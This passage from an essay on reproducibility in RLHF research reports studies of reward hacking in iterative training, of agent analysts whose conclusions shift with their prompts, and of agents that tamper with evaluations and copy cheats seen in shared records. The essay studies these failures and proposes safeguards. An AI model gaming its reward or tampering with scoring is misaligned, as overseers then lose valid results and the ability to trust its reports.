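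Experiments with small reward models may be especially misleading. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studied training in which the reward model keeps learning from the language model's latest answers. The language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the new data then reinforce them. In experiments with small networks, this failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. A method that prevents it could therefore look essential at a small scale but make little difference at a larger one.

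A multiverse analysis on small models is therefore better for identifying which choices matter than for estimating how large an effect will be. A sensible team would use the small models to pick two or three influential settings, then preregister a short grid of those settings for one larger model. If the gap has the same sign at both sizes, the general claim becomes much more convincing.

### AI agents as analysts

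AI agents could do much of the work of setting up, monitoring and analyzing hundreds of runs. They don't reduce the GPU time needed for training, but they make it very cheap to reanalyze existing results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models analyze three data sets, each with a fixed hypothesis and quantity to estimate. An AI auditor passed 67% of the 4,946 analyses. On every data set, the analyses that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

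Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraged others to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected 57% of analyses from the agents with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% from agents with neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect.

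The prompt is therefore another choice that can change a result and that papers could easily leave unreported. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts with the code and data, and reporting all the analyses as a distribution. A preregistration should also fix which model the agents use and how many attempts they get. Otherwise a team could request a hundred analyses and publish the one it likes, without any extra training runs.

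Agents could also test how complete a methods section is. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented analysis of one human team and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the undocumented choices hardly mattered in that case. For an RLHF paper, several agents could each write the training code from the published description. The differences between their programs would show which choices the paper left unreported, and researchers would only have to train models for the differences that looked important.

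Agents that share a workspace need more supervision. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. If one agent in a 432-run study raised its score by tampering with the evaluation, others could copy it, and the specification curve would look consistent even though the scores were invalid. Agents in such a study should not see one another's runs, and the final scoring should use prompts and code that no agent can read or change.
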